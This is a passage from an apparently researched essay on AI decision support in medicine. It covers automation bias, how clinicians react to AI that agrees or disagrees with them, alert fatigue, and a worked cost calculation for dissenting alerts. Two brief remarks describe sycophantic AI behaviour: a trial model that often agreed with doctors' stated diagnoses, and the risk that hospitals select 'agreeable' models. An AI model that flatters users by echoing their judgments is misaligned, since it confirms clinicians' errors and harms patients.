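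Mistakes that clinicians and AI share may do more damage than bad responses to disagreement. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk that ear infections would return. Almost none changed a wrong judgment that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. A count of the four outcomes would leave them out because it covers only disagreements.

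Agreement from one adviser can also lead people to dismiss another who disagrees. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams saw answers from two AI systems. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 per cent of the time. When one system agreed with the team's wrong answer, teams rejected the other system's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Quiz players aren't clinicians, but a doctor who asks two models about the breathless woman could similarly dismiss the one that disagrees because the other agrees.

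### Explanations, stated confidence and timing

Explanations often make all advice more persuasive instead of helping clinicians tell good advice from bad. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians followed correct advice 34 per cent of the time when they thought no citation supported it and 77 per cent when they thought at least one did. Believing that a citation supported the advice also made them much more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The police officers trusted the AI no more when it gave explanations. The quiz players relied on superficial features of explanations, such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

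There is less evidence on stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends drawing attention to cases where the AI is confident and the user usually struggles. That seems sensible, but it requires a record of where each doctor struggles as well as an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy.

Time pressure makes people more likely to follow AI advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues' experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. But time pressure weakened the link between how close the AI's advice was to their own view and how closely they followed it, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps hurried experts rely on the AI whatever it recommends, so automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias.

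### Would clinicians abandon a tool that disagrees?

A tool that often disagrees might annoy clinicians until they ignore it or switch it off. Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are so many. It also describes "rejection bias", in which clinicians dismiss AI advice because it contradicts their intuition. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that in some of them clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected.

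The trials give some reason for optimism. At least 95 per cent of the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial said they would use the tool in their daily work, although it criticised their diagnoses. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and the model often agreed with doctors who gave their diagnoses first. In Kenya, clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in nearly half of all consultations, although they had to press a button to get its advice, and usage rose over three months. The later version works automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) explains that this version marks its feedback green, yellow or red according to severity, and issues alerts only when needed. In the trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

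However, clinicians' approval is not a good basis for choosing a tool. The Nigerian health workers overwhelmingly found the model's feedback helpful, but the physicians who examined the same patients barely saw a difference. People also tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a hospital that chose a model based on clinicians' satisfaction might well end up with an agreeable one.

### How often does a dissenting tool need to be right?

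Suppose a tool interrupts a doctor only when it disagrees, and either the tool or the doctor is right. How often the tool must be right to justify interrupting depends on how the doctor responds. We can make a rough calculation with figures borrowed from Chanda and colleagues, assuming the doctor acts on 64 per cent of right alerts and 35 per cent of wrong ones. Catching a clot adds 100 points, and reading an alert subtracts 1.

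If the alert recommends a scan, the doctor might lose 5 points for each needless scan she orders. If 5 of 100 alerts are right, she gains 5 × 0.64 × 100 = 320 points. She loses 95 × 0.35 × 5 = 166 points on needless scans and 100 on reading the alerts, so the tool is just worth having. If the alert instead recommends stopping treatment for heart failure, acting on a wrong one might do as much harm as catching a clot does good. The table shows how many of 100 alerts must then be right for the tool to be worth having, and what happens if alert fatigue makes the doctor act on only 10 per cent of right alerts and 5 per cent of wrong ones.

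| What the alert asks for | Cost of acting on a wrong alert | Right alerts needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A scan | 5 | 5 |
| A scan, with alert fatigue | 5 | 13 |
| A change of treatment | 100 | 37 |

A decision-support tool can be right much less often when it disagrees with a clinician than it is overall. The independent reader in *When is a second opinion worth having?* disputed 90 per cent of a doctor's wrong diagnoses and 20 per cent of her right ones. She was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so about two thirds of the disputes were justified. If she were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the same reader would dispute 45 wrong diagnoses and 190 right ones in every 1,000 diagnoses she made, so only 19 per cent of the disputes would be justified.

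By these figures, that reader should interrupt the breathless woman's doctor to suggest a scan, even if the doctor is tired of alerts. It should wait until the scan shows a clot before telling the doctor to stop treating heart failure.
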